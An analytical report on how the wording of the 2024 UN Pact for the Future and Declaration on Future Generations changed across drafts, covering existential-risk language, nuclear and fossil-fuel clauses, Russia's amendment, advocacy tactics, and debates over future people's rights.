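Advocates have least reason to regret losing the word "exponentially". It had stayed in the text from the June 2023 issues paper through three drafts, but nobody could show that the claim was true. The adopted text keeps the statement that present decisions have "an intergenerational multiplier effect", which makes the same point in less mathematical terms. Under the scoring rule this is weaker because the text claims less, but that can also make it easier to defend.

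### Gains in the follow-up

The zero draft listed an envoy, a meeting, an agenda item and a report as options, so states could have adopted only one of them. In Rev.3 they decided on the meeting, requested the report, and set a date for each. But the zero draft's options included an annual report and a review every five years, while Rev.3 provides for only one report and one review and drops the permanent place on the Assembly's agenda.

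The change from "encourage" to "request" in the envoy language in Rev.2 was a smaller advance than it looks, because the "[and/or]" remained and states could still choose the other options and leave out the envoy. A stronger verb inside brackets may mean only that somebody proposed it.

Rev.3 weakened the provision for an envoy and made the review certain. This looks like a trade in which states that disliked a new post accepted a meeting instead, though only the timing is on record. If so, it was not a bad trade, because "request" would have produced an official with an uncertain budget, while the meeting gives every government an occasion to ask the others what they have done.

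A person who compared only the first and last texts would miss the nuclear phrase, which appeared in the first commitment of the Declaration's Rev.3. It probably came from Rev.2 of the Pact, which four weeks earlier had states seeking "a safer world without nuclear weapons" in an effort to promote "international stability, peace and security". The Declaration's Rev.3 used both phrases, but the adopted commitment keeps only the one about stability, peace and security. Advocates cannot cite Rev.3 as agreed language, but they can treat it as a clue that some delegations wanted the nuclear reference and others did not.

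### The label in the Pact's opening

The Pact is much longer, and its structure changed more between drafts. Surasky (2024), in *Pact for the Future Rev-2 (Part 1)*, counted 63 paragraphs in Rev.1 and 82 in Rev.2. He also noted that the preamble was dropped from Rev.1 and later returned in a new version.

The zero draft included a sentence saying that humanity faced "a range of potentially catastrophic and existential risks". That sentence was missing from Rev.1 in May because the co-facilitators had set the whole chapeau aside, but anyone who searched for it would have concluded that negotiators had cut it. Leendertse and Gertze (2024), in *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future*, had told delegations on 9 May that the chapeau would be negotiated later, when the contents of the five chapters were clearer. Reading the covering letters before reacting to a draft can prevent this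 kind of mistake.

Rev.2 used the label again without "potentially", as "a growing range of catastrophic and existential risks". By Rev.4 the risks were "rising" and "many caused by the choices we make", and the adopted chapeau has the same wording. Every version of the chapeau has the label, and the wording became slightly stronger over time.

The next warning became weaker. In Rev.2, states that failed to change course risked "tipping irreversibly into a future of persistent crisis and breakdown". In the adopted text, states kept "existential" but deleted "irreversibly", the only nearby word that indicated what "existential" meant. The deletion matters because permanence separates an existential catastrophe from one that humanity survives and repairs, though most readers would see only a small edit. "Persistent" is a poor substitute because a crisis can persist for decades and then end.

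### Nuclear weapons as an existential threat

Paragraph 78 of the zero draft had states reaffirm that "nuclear weapons pose an existential threat to humanity", and Rev.1 kept the sentence. In Rev.2, a nuclear war "would visit devastation upon all mankind and could pose an existential threat". This revision attributed the danger to a war instead of the weapons and changed "pose" to "could pose". The wording about devastation closely resembles the preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the nuclear-armed states in that treaty could hardly reject it.

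The introduction to the adopted Pact's peace and security chapter states that nuclear war could threaten humanity's existence. The paragraph containing the nuclear commitments warns of devastation but does not repeat the word "existential". The label therefore survived here as well, but it now describes the world situation and no longer introduces a list of what governments should do about it.

The commitments changed too. The zero draft and Rev.1 both called on nuclear-armed states to work towards "further reductions" of their arsenals, and Rev.1 added "possession" to what international norms opposed. Rev.2 dropped both. Under Rev.2, states would instead reduce their "reliance" on the weapons, which a government can claim to have done without dismantling any.

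The headings changed too. In Rev.1, states would "accelerate progress towards a world free of nuclear weapons". In Rev.2, they would "act to achieve the goal" of such a world. In the final version, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), they would "advance the goal". Governments can advance a goal by making speeches about it, without the reduction in weapons that progress towards a nuclear-free world requires.

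The nuclear text is weaker than the zero draft, but it looks better when compared with the years before the summit. In a summary of the Pact, the United Nations called it the first recommitment to nuclear disarmament in nearly 15 years, because states committed to the goal of eliminating the weapons entirely. Both comparisons are fair, and advocates who report only one will sound too bitter or too pleased. The zero draft is the right baseline for judging what negotiators removed, and the last adopted text is the right one for judging whether states made progress.

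### Foreseeable harm

In paragraph 16 of the zero draft, states committed "to consciously avoid foreseeable harm to future generations". The wording was already cautious, because a government would not have to answer for harm it could not foresee. It was also the strongest sentence on future generations in the Pact, because it ruled something out.

The corresponding paragraph in Rev.1, now in the chapter on youth and future generations, called for decisions to take "greater account of the rights and interests of the generations to come". The adopted paragraph refers to needs and interests instead of rights and interests, adds that states should balance them against those of people alive now, and no longer includes the promise to avoid harm.

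Suppose a ministry studies a new toxic waste reservoir, predicts that it will leak in 150 years, and approves it because the alternative is expensive. This would break a commitment in the zero draft, but under the adopted wording the ministry could reply that it considered the future and found the present more important. The adopted wording tells governments what to consider before they act instead of limiting what they may do, a change that would be easy to miss because both versions sound protective.

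### The Emergency Platform

The Emergency Platform was the Secretary-General's proposal for quickly bringing together governments, UN bodies and others in a crisis that affects many countries and many parts of life at once. It would not have been a permanent organisation. For people concerned with global catastrophic risk, it was the most practical idea in the Pact, because it covered the response to a disaster whatever the cause.

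In paragraphs 131 to 133 of the zero draft, states would "encourage" the Secretary-General to write protocols and to convene a platform when a complex global shock occurred. The platform would have to respect sovereignty and leave existing bodies' responsibilities alone. Rev.1 was stronger because states would "request" him to convene platforms in response to future shocks. It also defined a complex global shock as an event with "severely disruptive and adverse consequences for a significant proportion of the global population" and effects across several sectors.

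Rev.2 omitted the request to convene emergency platforms. The Secretary-General would only develop protocols, in consultation with states, including criteria for starting and ending a platform. New wording protected "national ownership and consent" and the role of the Security Council. The adopted Pact does not provide for emergency platforms. In it, states ask the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to complex global shocks, within his existing authority.

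From Rev.1 onwards, the action kept its heading about strengthening the international response, so a reader who checked only the headings would have missed the platform's removal. Of the six facts, place and subject stayed the same, but the verb weakened from convening to considering.

Despite the losses, states still recognise complex global shocks as a category. Advocates can base their next proposal on the agreed definition, which covers engineered pandemics and volcanic winters without naming either.

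The envoy proposal had a similar history. In both cases the verb was strengthened to "request" in a middle draft and later weakened, and both proposals would have given the Secretariat a new role. Future proposals of this kind will probably meet the same resistance, and early improvements in their wording may not last.

### Why a label can outlast a right

The words "catastrophic and existential risks" made it into the opening paragraphs of the adopted Pact, but those paragraphs don't define the risks or assign anyone a task. The Declaration lost every phrase that gave rights to future generations, while the rights of living people stayed and in places became stronger.

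The label was probably kept, and the right dropped, because the label requires less of governments, though this is an inference. Governments can accept the label without changing policy, and each can apply it to whatever it fears most. A right would give critics something to cite against a government, and states had never accepted one for people who do not yet exist. The label also helps leaders by making their summit sound important. The Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future* (2024) quoted the label when describing the document.

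The drafts cannot rule out a rival explanation, that the label may have survived partly because nobody had time to contest it. Different ambassadors ran the two negotiations, and the Pact's chapeau came back only in July. Delegations then had about two months to object to the label, and they had many other paragraphs to argue over.

The two explanations have different implications for advocates. If the label survived because it placed no demands on governments, an advocate can expect to keep it next time but will struggle to attach a duty to it. If it survived because the negotiation was quick, it could be at risk in a slower one. The nuclear paragraph supports the explanation about demands. There, "existential threat" stood next to real demands on powerful governments from the first draft, and the phrase ended up elsewhere.

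### Whether weaker words bought wider support

A diplomat might object that this scoring misses the purpose of negotiation. States adopted the Pact and the Declaration without a vote, and an "opportunity" that every government accepts may be worth more than a "right" that sixty accept.

This is true of a particular phrase only if some government objected to the strong version, accepted the weak one, and would not have accepted the strong one in the end. Outsiders can usually confirm only that the government accepted the weak version. The record is at least consistent with an objection, because "opportunity" appeared in Rev.2 and stayed until adoption.

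Other evidence suggests that objectors do not always need a concession. Delegations broke silence on 20 paragraphs of the Declaration's Rev.3, but apart from copy-editing, only nine paragraphs changed between Rev.3 and the adopted text, including those on nuclear weapons, families and Indigenous Peoples. In September, states therefore adopted at least eleven disputed paragraphs with wording that some delegation had rejected in August. Those delegations may have won something elsewhere in the package, or they may have given way.

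Softening also failed to satisfy everyone. In the United Nations (2024) record of the adoption meeting, Russia warned that if its amendment failed, it would disassociate itself from the consensus on the Pact and its digital annex, putting on record that it was not part of the agreement. Its complaint was about protecting the intergovernmental nature of the UN, which replacing "rights" with "opportunity" did not address. Concessions on one subject will not necessarily win over a government that objects to another.

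A rough check uses two quantities from the earlier comparison of forums, the chance of agreement (*p*) and the share of the effect that remained (*k*). If softening a phrase halves *k*, it must more than double *p* to be worthwhile. This is impossible if the chance of agreement was already 50% or higher, since *p* cannot exceed 1. Many concessions are therefore not worth making for an organisation that cares about a single phrase.

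A delegation asked to concede a phrase would lose every other paragraph too if the talks failed, so it may sensibly give up the phrase for a small increase in the chance of adopting the rest. Advocates can expect even a friendly government to reason this way. It is better to agree with that government beforehand on which weaker wording would be acceptable than to learn about the concession from the next draft.

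### What a comparison of drafts can miss

The main obstacle is that outsiders can see what changed but not who changed it. In their letter of 14 May, Leendertse and Gertze told delegations that they would not attribute proposals to individual countries in the next reading or call for written inputs. They understandably wanted to encourage compromise. When they circulated Rev.3, they thanked delegations for "bridging proposals", many of which are now in the text, without naming the delegations or the proposals, according to a letter published by the United Nations (2024). An advocate who wants to know which government removed a phrase has to ask someone who was there, and should treat a single account with caution.

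Changes of style can also look like losses. The co-facilitators said they had shortened Rev.1 to avoid duplication and "reaffirmations", so a missing "we reaffirm" in that draft may mean only that the same promise was already in another treaty or paragraph. In the Declaration, "future-proof" decision-making became "evidence-based and future-proof" and then just "evidence-based". "Future-proof" was more likely dropped as jargon than as a retreat from long-term thinking, because the same sentence still promises "long-term thinking and planning". Two people who score the drafts separately and then compare their marks will catch many of these mistakes.

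The zero draft is itself a compromise. Global Policy Forum (2024) reported that Leendertse, when presenting it, said she had tried to keep it ambitious while remaining aware of what was politically feasible. Measuring losses from that draft therefore understates how much advocates gave up. An organisation should put its own submission in the first column of the table, before the zero draft, so that it can also see what that draft left out.

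## Defending wording that is caught up in other disputes

Comparing drafts cannot show which government was behind a change, but governments sometimes reveal this themselves. On 7 October 2024, two weeks after the summit, delegations put their complaints about the Pact and its annexes on record in a debate in New York. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), shows that speakers objected to one another's positions on money, families, national sovereignty and oil, but that none objected to protecting people who do not exist yet.

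These disputes are older than the Declaration. A sentence about the future gets caught up in one when it contains a word that one side needs or the other side fears. An advocate has to identify that word before trying to defend the rest of the sentence.

### Development and historical responsibility

Developing countries had reason to be wary of new promises. Nepal's prime minister told the summit that only 17% of the Sustainable Development Goal targets were on track, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). A government still waiting for help due by 2030 can reasonably ask why it should spend negotiating time on the year 2150.

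In October, states made the point less bluntly. Egypt said ending poverty and hunger must be an essential goal when states carry out the summit's decisions, including the Declaration. Cuba called faster progress on the 2030 goals the Pact's "primary purpose". Pakistan said actions on those goals should not be linked to any other commitment in the Pact.

The Declaration added little cost that would compete with development aid. The UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024) records that, when the Assembly adopted it, the Secretariat said the report on implementation would need extra money in 2028 and the cost of the review meeting could not yet be estimated. The fear of competition with aid makes more sense if it is about attention and the conditions placed on funding. For instance, a development bank might refuse to finance a poor country's gas plant, citing the interests of people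 not yet born.

Developing countries wanted the text to include "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, all states share a duty to protect the environment, but developed countries bear more of it because they put more pressure on it and have more money and technology. Rev.3 of the Declaration mentioned the principle in the paragraph on the environment. Surasky reports that the co-facilitators kept it on 9 September but warned that talks on the Pact could still change that paragraph. According to Egypt, the principle entered the Pact's development chapter only in "the last stretch of the negotiations". Egypt added that states had accepted the same paragraph at the 2023 development summit, so the principle's supporters could cite agreed language.

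Two weeks after everyone had accepted the paragraph, they disagreed about what it meant, and each side could claim success. China said the principle applied "across all areas of development". Pakistan, speaking for sixteen like-minded countries, thanked the Assembly's President for extending it to the whole of sustainable development. The European Union said it applied in the "strict context of climate action".

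This dispute comes up in debates about future generations because the argument for obligations to them also applies to the past, which advocates tend to overlook. If people alive now owe something to people in 2150, then people in 1950 owed something to those alive now, and the countries that burned most of the coal still exist and can be asked to pay compensation. Britain's delegate seems to have recognized this risk. He said that the Declaration "cannot therefore impose obligations or liability on anyone", and that nothing in it affected the legal rule against holding states responsible retrospectively.

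The principle of differentiated responsibilities does no obvious harm to a sentence about extinction if it governs only who pays, not whether states act. "States will monitor dangerous pathogens, with developed countries bearing more of the cost" still commits states to monitoring. "States will monitor dangerous pathogens in accordance with their differentiated responsibilities" is riskier, because every government can read it as a reason to wait for another to act.

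### Families

The Declaration's drafts contained a clause on families from Rev.1 onwards, and the adopted text refers to "family-oriented policies". Someone new to these negotiations might expect this to be the least controversial clause in the document, because everyone has a family and most people come to care about later generations through their families.

Governments disagree over whether the wording should be singular or plural. Iran told the Assembly that it insisted on "the family", as the natural and fundamental unit of society, instead of "families". Many conservative governments take the singular to mean a married man and woman with their children, and the plural to allow for other arrangements. The European Union had told the same meeting earlier that "various forms of family exist" and that they must be compatible with gender equality and children's rights.

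Both sides of the dispute over "the family" can cite agreed UN language. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights calls the family "the natural and fundamental group unit of society", and the 1994 population conference in Cairo accepted that various forms of the family exist. Arguing over which is the true UN position therefore cannot settle the dispute.

"Family-oriented policies" avoids the choice, because an adjective is neither singular nor plural. A government can use the phrase to defend child benefits for single mothers or a campaign for traditional marriage. The families paragraph differs between Rev.3 and the adopted text, but it is not in Surasky's list of the changes the co-facilitators made on 9 September. Somebody must have settled it in the last two weeks, while the text was with the President of the Assembly.

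The other half of the dispute was over reproductive health, and the side that wanted it mentioned lost outright. Canada and Australia regretted that the Declaration did not mention sexual and reproductive health and rights, and Australia called the omission "a grave denial of human rights". Canada also said that, since the Pact and its annexes are one text, the Pact's references to reproductive rights also cover future generations of women and girls.

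For an advocate worried about extinction, the main lesson of the families clause is to be careful with vocabulary. "Our children's children", "the unborn" and "the continuation of the human family" all sound warmer than "future generations", but each would bring this dispute into an unrelated paragraph. Some delegations already fear that opponents of abortion will use the existing wording.

### Russia's amendment and the vote

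By mid-September, delegations had broken silence on successive drafts of the Pact. The President of the Assembly, Philémon Yang of Cameroon, made final changes and submitted the text on Friday 20 September, two days before the summit. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Syria proposed an amendment the same day.

The amendment, as the UN General Assembly circulated it, was one paragraph long. In it, states would reaffirm that intergovernmental decisions drive the UN, and that the UN must not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", a phrase from Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. They would also ask the Secretary-General to evaluate whether the UN and its programmes complied with this duty, and to propose ways of avoiding duplicated work.

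The evaluation would have had more practical effect than the principle, which was the focus of press reports at the time. If a UN health official had criticised a country's unsafe virus laboratory, for example, that country's government could have used the amendment to ask the Secretary-General to list the criticism as interference.

DW's *UN reform plan adopted despite Russian opposition* (2024) reported that diplomats had expected Russia to accept the compromise in the end. But ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* reported that the Secretary-General arrived on Sunday morning with three speeches: one for adoption, one for rejection and one in case the result was unclear.

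Sergey Vershinin, Russia's deputy foreign minister, spoke first. He pointed out that the 2022 mandate required a text "agreed in advance by consensus", which this one was not, and asked Yang to let negotiations continue. He said delegations had never sat at a table and negotiated the Pact paragraph by paragraph, and that the co-facilitators had taken dictation mainly from Western countries. If the Assembly insisted on going ahead, he wanted it to add the amendment, which he said would protect the global South from "the collective West".

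Part of this was fair. Delegations did comment on the Pact paragraph by paragraph, but the co-facilitators, two ambassadors, then decided what to write, and Pakistan's like-minded group later said that this method should not set a precedent. South Africa, on the other hand, called the negotiations "intensive and transparent" and said everyone had had a chance to speak, which is consistent with the co-facilitators deciding the wording.

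The Republic of the Congo then took the floor for the African Group and proposed that the Assembly take no decision on the amendment. This is a no-action motion. Rule 74 of the Assembly's procedure, which governs it, is formally about adjourning a debate, and it works as follows:

1. Any delegation can make the motion while the Assembly is discussing the proposal.
2. Two others may speak in favour and two against.
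3. The Assembly votes on the motion immediately, and a simple majority of those voting yes or no is enough.
4. If the motion passes, the proposal never comes to a vote. If it fails, the Assembly goes back to the proposal itself.

Mexico and Cameroon spoke in favour. Mexico said that nobody had raised the text of the amendment during the negotiations, and that it too would have liked to propose changes on matters important to it. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, called the motion a "procedural manoeuvre" and said that delegations had raised the substance and been ignored. Belarus asked members to consider what the amendment contained. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions.

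The procedure lets a government block a proposal without opposing its content. Many of the 143 care strongly about non-interference, and voting the amendment down directly would have meant rejecting words taken from the Charter. The motion let them say instead, as Mexico did, that the amendment had come too late.

An African sponsor mattered because Russia claimed to be defending developing countries, a claim that was harder to make when the largest regional group of them asked it to stop. Vershinin had predicted that the West would "hide behind the back of the global South", and he could have cited a German motion as proof. ABC News reported that some diplomats saw the African and Mexican opposition as a blow to Moscow, given Russia's inroads in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and the Central African Republic.

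Of Africa's 54 nations, 42 voted for the motion, Sudan voted against, Algeria abstained, and ten cast no vote, including all four of the countries just named, although ABC News wrote that all 54 opposed Russia. A spokesman who takes a position in a group's name cannot ensure that its members will turn up to vote.

Russia also failed to keep most of its negotiating partners on its side. Of the sixteen like-minded countries for which Pakistan later spoke, only Iran, Nicaragua and Syria joined Russia in voting against the motion. Egypt, Libya and Zimbabwe voted for it. Seven others, including China and Pakistan, abstained, and two did not vote. These twelve countries shared many of Russia's complaints but evidently did not want the summit to fail over them.

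Yang then asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the Pact, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The 143 to 7 vote was therefore in favour of dropping the amendment. It is often quoted as the vote on the Pact, and even Earth Negotiations Bulletin described it as a vote on the amendment itself.

Russia carried out its threat, "distancing itself from the consensus" on the Pact and the Global Digital Compact, in the words of TASS's *UNGA member countries adopt Pact for the Future, despite Russia's objection*. The next day, Vershinin said that provisions without consensus imposed no obligations on Russia, according to Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024).

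But it did not distance itself from the Declaration on Future Generations. In October its delegate offered to work on the basis of the Declaration "in its entirety", and cited it as proof that consensus was still possible at the UN. This may be partly because the Declaration had by then lost its nuclear reference and its rights for future people. The dispute that nearly blocked the whole package was about other subjects, and the Declaration was at risk because it was attached to them.

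### How the fossil-fuel wording left and came back

In December 2023, nearly 200 governments at the climate conference in Dubai called for a transition away from fossil fuels. The Pact's zero draft of 26 January 2024 repeated the call in similar words and added a commitment to set a deadline for ending fossil-fuel subsidies, according to Common Dreams. Later versions dropped every reference to fossil fuels. According to an AFP report in Kyiv Post, the references disappeared only "weeks" before the summit, but they disappeared earlier if Common Dreams is right.

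A group of 77 former leaders, Nobel laureates and scientists, including Mary Robinson and the Dalai Lama, then published a letter asking for the wording back. The campaign for a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty organised it. The letter came out on a Tuesday, no earlier than 13 August, because one signatory was already running Bangladesh's interim government, a post he took up on 8 August. The wording was in the text that states adopted on 22 September, so it returned within about six weeks of the letter, and possibly much sooner.

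The earlier agreement on the Dubai wording is a simpler explanation than the campaign's influence, although the timing does allow the campaign to claim success. States had accepted the wording nine months before, so any delegation could ask for it again and leave those who refused to justify their refusal. Several delegations had reason to ask, since the European Union, Switzerland and Colombia all spoke in support of the transition in October. Colombia also complained that consensus had been hard to reach despite the existing agreement.

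The restored wording also looks more like the Dubai text than the letter. The signatories wanted governments to manage and finance a move away from the *extraction* of coal, oil and gas. The Pact, as Colombia described it, calls for a transition away from fossil fuels "in energy systems", which is about how countries use fuel. The letter may have strengthened some minister's resolve, but no delegate has publicly said that their instructions changed because of it, and without such a statement we can't establish that the letter caused the wording's return.

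Iran objected that the Pact departed from the Dubai agreement by leaving out that the shift away from fossil fuels was voluntary and depended on national circumstances. A delegation that copies only part of an agreed sentence loses some of the protection of agreed language, because the other side can ask for the rest.

### Moves to make before an objection

An explanatory note is the defence that takes the least effort. The co-facilitators of the Declaration issued one with Rev.1 and another with Rev.2, according to the United Nations' list, while Rev.3 went out with a letter and a three-day deadline. An advocate can write a similar page for a friendly delegation in an afternoon, saying what a phrase means, where states have used it before and what it does not require. A note works when the objection comes from confusion, as it may have with "future-proofing", but not when the objector already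 understands the phrase. It can also backfire by showing opponents implications they had missed.

Finding sponsors in several regions takes much longer, a matter of months, and means giving up a good deal of control, since each sponsor will want to change something. It helps most when the real objection is to who is proposing the wording, as Congo's motion showed. A sentence sponsored by three governments that rarely vote together, say Jamaica, Kenya and Norway, is hard to dismiss as any one party's project. The approach backfires if the sponsors look like a front for a foreign research centre, or if one of them trades the sentence away in a negotiation that the others know nothing about.

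The third preparation is a list of fallback wordings, agreed with the sponsors before anyone objects. A delegate with three days to answer a draft has no time to consult an organisation on another continent. The Declaration's nuclear phrase shows what can happen without such a list. On 9 September the co-facilitators changed "seeking a safer world without nuclear weapons" to "steadfastly advancing our efforts" towards one. One delegation still had concerns about the paragraph, and by 22 September the nuclear reference was gone. Someone may have had a milder version ready, but none got into the text.

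Most people would write such a list as a ladder, from strong to weak. It is better to write it by objection, so that the sponsor gives up only what the objector actually minds. Take this sentence:

*We will reduce global catastrophic risks, including risks of human extinction, and review our progress in 2028.*

| Objection | Fallback | What the sponsor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| People need help now | Add "while ending poverty and hunger among people alive today" | Nothing about extinction |
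| Rich countries should pay | Add "in line with paragraph 20 of the Pact for the Future", the paragraph on differentiated responsibilities | Clarity about who pays, which both sides already read differently |
| The UN will interfere in national affairs | Add "through measures that each state chooses" | The chance to insist on a particular measure |
| "Extinction" sounds alarmist | Replace "risks of human extinction" with "threats to the perpetuation of humankind", which echoes UNESCO's 1997 declaration | Some plainness |
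| No new commitments | "We request the Secretary-General to report in 2028 on global catastrophic risks, including risks of human extinction" | The commitment, though the subject, a task and a date remain |

If negotiators accommodate both the first and third objections, the sentence becomes "We will reduce global catastrophic risks, including risks of human extinction, through measures that each state chooses and while ending poverty and hunger among people alive today, and review our progress in 2028." The wording is clumsy in a way familiar to diplomats, but it still contains a commitment, the word "extinction" and a date.

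The last row is the weakest wording the sponsors should accept. They should prefer no sentence at all to anything weaker, such as "We note the importance of discussing long-term challenges". Drawing up the list requires an awkward conversation about what everyone would settle for. The serious danger is a leak, because an opponent who has seen the weakest acceptable wording will refuse anything stronger. The sponsors should therefore not email the list to forty partner organisations.

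### Moves to make once the wording is under attack

A defender can trade when another delegation badly wants something the defender can easily give up. An outside organisation has nothing to offer in such a deal and depends on a government to make it. One concession was the paragraph on differentiated responsibilities. The like-minded group thanked Yang for it, but in the same speech it recorded reservations about two other paragraphs. Even so, most of the group did not vote with Russia when Russia's amendment came to the floor. The concession may have contributed to that, though nobody has said so. Trading can also backfire over time by encouraging more objections.

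Public pressure suits fewer cases than campaigners tend to think. It works only when the government minds being embarrassed, the text is still open, and the government has accepted the wording before, so that it can give way without appearing to lose. The fossil-fuel letter met at least the last two conditions. A letter about "existential risk" would have less previously accepted wording to cite. Gathering famous signatures takes weeks, and publicity can harden a position that a delegate might have dropped quietly. It also feeds the suspicion that outsiders are writing the text. Russia complained in October that the role of non-governmental organisations in the revised drafts was "still unclear".

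A friendly delegation can also break silence on a draft that has weakened the sentence. This is the strongest move available to a single state, and it works best when the objector proposes replacement wording and other states join the objection. A state objecting alone is unlikely to succeed. According to Surasky's list, the co-facilitators left about fifteen of the 20 disputed paragraphs in the Declaration's Rev.3 unchanged on 9 September. The objector also loses goodwill, and loses more as the summit approaches.

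Breaking silence to recover one phrase can backfire, because it reopens the text for everyone. Other governments may use the extra week to remove a different phrase that the government breaking silence also wanted. Switzerland regretted that the Pact had lost its action on climate and security, which it said the vast majority of states had accepted after the last silence procedure. The European Union, Canada and Australia were also disappointed.

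Once the text is final, a state can still make a statement for the record. Austria's is a good model. Austria joined the consensus on the Pact but regretted the weakened paragraphs on disarmament, and declared that they did "not represent agreed language" for any other disarmament negotiation. This was an attempt to stop a bad compromise from becoming a precedent. Canada, by contrast, used its statement to give existing wording a stronger reading.

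Such statements take a few minutes of speaking time and do the most good when several governments from different regions make the same one. They are not binding, and they encourage other governments to make similar ones. Russia said that the provisions it disliked must not pass automatically into other UN documents, which is nearly what Austria had said about disarmament. A government that wants its own reservation respected will find it harder to dismiss Russia's.

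## Preventing harmful uses of future-generations language

A government that quotes the Declaration in ten years will probably not look up what Canada or Russia put on record about it. It will use the words for whatever purpose they allow. Critics most fear that the language will be used to oppose abortion, support coercive population policy, excuse neglect of people alive now, or justify emergency powers as a pretext. All four uses have some precedent, but little of it involves UN texts about future generations.

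### What has happened and what critics predict

The fear about abortion arises because neither a fetus nor a person who will be living in 2150 has been born yet. Chiu (2026), in *The Impact of Abortion Laws on the Rights of Future Generations*, treats fetuses as part of the class that activists represent in climate lawsuits, and argues that recognising a fetus as a person could affect how judges treat the rest of the class. Aguocha (2025), in *Fetal and Abortion Rights Under the Maastricht Principles*, argues that a text on the rights of future people contradicts itself if it denies embryos and fetuses any legal protection, but accepts that the mother's interests should prevail in a conflict.

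These arguments come from scholars, and it is still a prediction that a government or court will act on them. At the summit, the Holy See (2024) had an obvious chance to connect future generations with abortion but did not. It asked states to consider the needs and interests of future generations, and separately entered a reservation stating that it does not regard abortion as part of reproductive health. Priests for Life praised the reservation in *Pro-life leader thanks Vatican for statement on UN 'Pact for the Future'* (2024).

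Coercive population policy has a much worse record, and China's was explicitly linked to future generations. In September 1980 the Chinese Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child, citing the health and happiness of later generations among its reasons. Forced abortions and sterilisations followed. In Romania, the government banned most abortions in 1966 to raise the birth rate, and thousands of women died after illegal abortions.

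Neither government needed a UN declaration. A government worried about falling births will probably cite one now, and concern about extinction makes this easier. Colb (2009), in *To Whom Do We Refer When We Speak of Obligations*, points out that people who discuss duties to future generations ordinarily assume that such generations will exist. The duties they discuss are conditional, in the sense that if people live here in 2150, they will need clean water. An advocate who wants to prevent extinction has to add that there *should* be people in 2150, and a pro-birth government can readily agree.

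Neglect of people alive today is harder to document because governments seldom state it as policy. The 1916 law that founded the US National Park Service required it to leave the parks unimpaired for the enjoyment of future generations. The service later cleared a Native village in Yosemite whose residents' ancestors had lived in the valley long before the park existed. The law's wording may not have been the reason, but it gave those residents no protection.

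Current predictions of misuse are mostly about budgets. In *Right to development of children and future generations*, Deva (2024) lists unsustainable public debt among the things that undermine the rights of future generations. He also wants governments to spend more on children, but a finance minister could quote the line about debt to justify cutting child benefit.

Governments have used real dangers to take excessive powers. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree during the pandemic without setting an end date, though it repealed the law that June. Critics expect human survival to be a longer-lasting excuse, because the risk of extinction doesn't end as an outbreak eventually does. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, so a government could try to claim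 that extinction risk is a permanent emergency.

### The Maastricht Principles

The most thorough attempt to address these fears is the *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), 36 principles on what states and others owe to future people. Sandra Liebenberg, a South African law professor, chaired the seven-member drafting group. Its other members included two former UN special rapporteurs, a Cree lawyer, and staff of Oxfam America and an environmental law centre. According to Suárez Franco and Liebenberg, the project began in 2017, and experts adopted the text at a seminar in Maastricht on 3 February 2023.

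No state negotiated the Maastricht Principles. The July 2023 edition lists 58 endorsers, many of them current or former UN experts, all acting "in personal capacity". Maastricht University has since counted more than 75 endorsing organisations and individuals. Deva is one of the 58, so his report's favourable account of the Principles is not independent support.

The drafters describe the Maastricht Principles as both a statement of existing law and a "progressive interpretation and development" of it. They do not mark which principles belong to which group, and a sceptical government's lawyer would put most of them in the second. The drafters' own *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) concedes that international law has no authoritative definition of future generations.

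The Principles are unusually direct about reproductive rights. Principle 4(c) states that nothing in them recognises a right of embryos or fetuses to be born or obliges anyone to give birth. It also rules out reading the Principles as accepting interference with the bodily autonomy of "women, girls, and others who can become pregnant", including their decisions about abortion. Basson and colleagues add that courts and other bodies should reject any attempt to restrict a pregnant person's rights in the name of future generations. They argue that no human rights body has recognised a fetus as having a right to life. Opponents can cite the preamble of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which mentions protection "before as well as after birth", but the commentary interprets this as a reference to health care for mothers.

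No principle sets a desirable population size. Principle 4(c) rules out compulsory births, and because it protects decisions about pregnancy, it also rules out forced abortion. It offers weaker protection against forced sterilisation because men cannot become pregnant, and most of the people India's government sterilised in its mid-1970s campaign were men. They would have to rely on Principle 3, the general rule that states may restrict rights only as international law already allows. Another principle treats reproductive technologies that threaten future people's health or bodily integrity as a violation, and a government hostile to fertility treatment might cite it to justify restrictions.

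Principle 7 is also meant to protect people alive now. States must remedy present violations of rights, both for the victims' sake and so that later generations do not inherit the damage. They must restrict activities that harm future people, but these restrictions must not "impair or nullify" the rights of the living or put disproportionate burdens on disadvantaged groups.

The designed edition of July 2023 (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) omits a safeguard, the clause on abortion. Paragraph 4(c) instead repeats an earlier paragraph about general principles of law. This looks like a copying mistake, because the commentary still defends the clause.

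The clause also appears, almost word for word, in the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Duties to the future through an intergenerational equity lens* (2024), a set of questions and answers by a group of 19 UN bodies. But states did not negotiate that document either, so an advocate cannot cite the clause as agreed language.

### Should future people have rights?

Deva criticised the draft Declaration for avoiding the language of rights, and in his report he gives two main reasons for using it. First, calling something a right adds weight to the claim and places an obligation on somebody, which courts can then interpret. Second, it gives present and future people equal standing when their claims conflict, and judges can settle the conflict with existing tests such as proportionality, under which a measure must not do more harm than its purpose justifies.

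Critics object that people who do not exist cannot hold anything, including rights. Deva replies that having a right is different from exercising it. This is true of a newborn baby, who has rights but cannot assert them. However, the baby exists, so the reply does not answer the objection.

Basson and colleagues have a better answer. Nobody can name the people who will live in Mumbai at the end of 2180, but we can foresee that they will lack basic rights if people today behave in certain ways. They argue that this foresight is enough for people today to owe those future residents something.

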